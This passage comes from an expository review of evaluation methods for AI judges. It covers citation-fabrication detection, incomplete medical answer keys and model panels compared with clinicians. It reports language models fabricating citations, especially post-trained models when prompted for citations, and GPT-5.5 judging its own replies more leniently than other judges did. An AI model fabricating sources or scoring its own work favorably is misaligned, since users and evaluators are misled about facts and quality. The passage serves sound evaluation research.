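The 96% is only modestly better than the 88% a program would have scored by accepting every citation, since 88% of the sample was real. Naboulsi later labeled 150 citations from the main collection, including many more fabricated ones. After weighting to match the whole collection, the two stages together were right 71.9% of the time, compared with 54.6% for accepting everything. The judge was right about 43 of the 45 citations it rescued as real and 48 of the 60 it called fabricated.

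But the judge saw only the citations that the lookup had flagged, so it couldn't reject a fake that the lookup had accepted. It could reduce false rejects by approving real works, but each fake it approved by mistake added a false accept. Zhou and Lin got their best results with the reverse design, which checked sources for the claims that the panel had accepted.

Naboulsi hand-checked 20 of the citations the lookup had accepted and found that 8 were fabricated. The judge then re-examined 6,852 of the 8,860, leaving out those that could not affect the study's results. It classified 1,836 of them (26.8%) as fabricated and could not verify another 188.

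Among answers with citations, this correction raised the share containing a fabricated one from 50.6% to 56.3%. It also changed the study's comparisons, because the missed fakes were not spread evenly. Post-trained models, which have been taught to follow instructions, fabricated citations more often when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked only for a long answer. The correction widened this gap from 12.6 to 28.4 percentage points.

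In a pilot with citations from Claude Haiku, the judge disagreed with only 4.3% of the lookup's acceptances, so trusting them seemed safe. Naboulsi suspects that the later models more often attached a real identifier to the wrong work, but he did not establish this. A lookup that works on one model's citations may need retesting on another's.

The judge also labeled more citations as fabricated as the run went on. The share rose from 37% of the first 16,500 citations to 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations was nearly the same. The judge searched less thoroughly for a while, but the share stayed at about 50% even after its searching recovered, and Naboulsi could not explain why. Regular tests on citations with known answers would reveal such a change.

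Neither stage measured whether real papers supported the claims they were cited for. Naboulsi had planned a separate count of citations that misrepresented real papers, but the judge never used that category. Such errors are common in published papers, so these models very likely made some too. A citation to a real paper that did not support the claim would probably have passed.

### Medical errors that people missed

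All of these comparisons treat human labels as the truth. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested how complete such labels are. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and had told the chatbot to insert an error in 140 of them. Twenty annotators, including medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, marked which sections contained errors. GPT-5 then judged the same sections.

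The researchers sent 834 sections to adjudicators, mostly because the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. General practitioners reviewed each section using their own knowledge, and fact-checkers separately looked for published evidence.

| | Errors caught, according to practitioners | Errors caught, according to fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% |

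Both groups of adjudicators confirmed about 90% of GPT-5's flags. The annotators who were medical professionals caught the fewest errors, only 12% according to the practitioners, possibly because they could rely on memory while the other annotators had to find at least one source for each answer. The comparison is rough because the groups saw different sections.

GPT-5 also passed 173 sections in which the practitioners found an error. Most of these had been flagged by at least one annotator. Someone who replaced the annotators with GPT-5 would catch many more errors overall but miss some that the annotators had found.

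The adjudicators sometimes disagreed with each other. Two practitioners reviewing the same section disagreed in 22 of 114 cases, and two fact-checkers disagreed in 66 of 203. The adjudicators read comments from GPT-5 and the annotators before reaching a final verdict. Practitioners reported an error in 65% of their reviews before they read the comments and in 85% afterward. The comments may have helped them find real errors they had missed, but they could also have accepted GPT-5's mistakes when its comments were wrong but convincing.

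### How an incomplete answer key changes the score

The annotators agreed unanimously on 1,339 sections and marked only six as errors. GPT-5 found five of the six. Only 2% of its flags were right according to the annotators' labels, but about 90% were right after adjudication. The original labels alone would have made GPT-5 seem to raise far too many false alarms to be useful.

To see why this happens, suppose that 100 of 1,000 sections contain errors and that annotators find only 20 of them. Judge A catches 75 of the 100 errors, including 15 of the 20 that the annotators found, and wrongly flags 8 good sections. Judge B catches the same 20 errors as the annotators and flags nothing else.

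| | Errors caught, by the key | Flags that are right, by the key | Errors really caught | Flags really right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 75% | 18% | 75% | 90% |
| Judge B | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Judge B gets a perfect score because it misses the same errors as the annotators. In general, suppose the annotators find a share *h* of the errors, a judge is no more likely to catch those errors than the others, and the key never marks a good section as wrong. If a share *P* of the judge's flags is correct, only *P* × *h* of them will match the key, here 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%.

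A panel with a veto rule is especially likely to be marked wrong unfairly when the answer key is incomplete. If one judge notices a real error that the annotators missed, the panel rejects the claim, and the rejection is scored as false. Some of the rejections scored as false in earlier comparisons of strict panels may therefore have been correct.

Cecil and Freedman found the same problem in MedExpert, an existing collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that were labeled correct in the published collection, and practitioners confirmed errors in 51 of them. Some errors were trivial or outside what the collection was meant to measure, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis. Another error concerned how much bleeding is normal after that procedure, which could matter a great deal to a patient.

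Adding a judge's findings to the key helps but also favors that judge. The key then includes errors that GPT-5 found but mostly omits those that it and all the annotators missed. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again, it caught 67% of the errors in the practitioners' key, and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 59%. Some of Gemini's apparent false alarms may have been real errors that nobody had reviewed.

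One remedy is to let checkers dispute the answer key. *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) tests claims from AI-written research reports this way. A checker that disagrees with a label must submit evidence, and an auditor then decides whether to change the label. PhD-level specialists working without help labeled only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims correctly. After four rounds of this process, their accuracy was 90.9%. People therefore seem to be much better at settling a specific dispute than at finding every error. The process still can't correct a mistake shared by the original annotator and all the checkers, because no checker would dispute the label.

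*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) is more cautious with biomedical claims. Its main comparison uses only the items that two biotechnology students rated identically, and it leaves their disagreements unresolved. This avoids choosing a doubtful answer but probably excludes many of the hardest items.

### Panels compared with clinicians

The same panel of model judges can look too lenient or too strict depending on which clinician it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would recognize that information was missing instead of answering confidently, so the test measures caution, not factual accuracy. The same four models judged all 200 replies, and two independent clinicians rated 50 of them.

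The stricter clinician approved 26 of the 50 replies. The table compares several ways of using the judges with that clinician's verdicts.

| Rule for accepting a reply | False accepts (of 24) | False rejects (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone accepts | 17 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 alone accepts | 9 | 2 |
| At least two of four accept | 16 | 1 |
| At least three of four accept | 12 | 3 |
| All four accept | 8 | 3 |

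Adding three other judges to Grok, the strictest, made almost no difference. The four-judge veto wrongly accepted one fewer reply than Grok alone and wrongly rejected one more. It accepted eight of the 24 bad replies, but would have accepted only about two if the judges had made independent errors at their individual rates.

The second clinician was more lenient and approved 35 replies. Against those verdicts, the veto had five false accepts and nine false rejects, so the panel was too strict rather than too lenient. The two clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 replies, perhaps partly because some of the shortened messages could still be answered safely.

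Choosing judges from different companies did prevent the results from relying only on a model that was lenient toward its own replies. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them overconfident on average.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six openly available models on German hospital documents. In one task, the judges looked for harmful errors in letters explaining cancer treatment recommendations to patients. The best judge missed 10% of the errors that experts marked as major or critical and raised many false alarms. A model adapted for medicine, medgemma-27b-it, caught only 13% of these errors with one of its prompts. Combining several models brought no measurable gain over a single judge, although the researchers tried only one way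 of combining them.

A panel did much better in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, where ten models voted on whether particular facts appeared in clinical summaries. On one set of summaries, the panel's kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, well above that of any single model and above a single physician's 0.67. The models had a narrower task than in the other medical tests, since they only had to look for a stated fact, not find whatever might be wrong. The majority of seven physicians was also a steadier standard than one or two clinicians.
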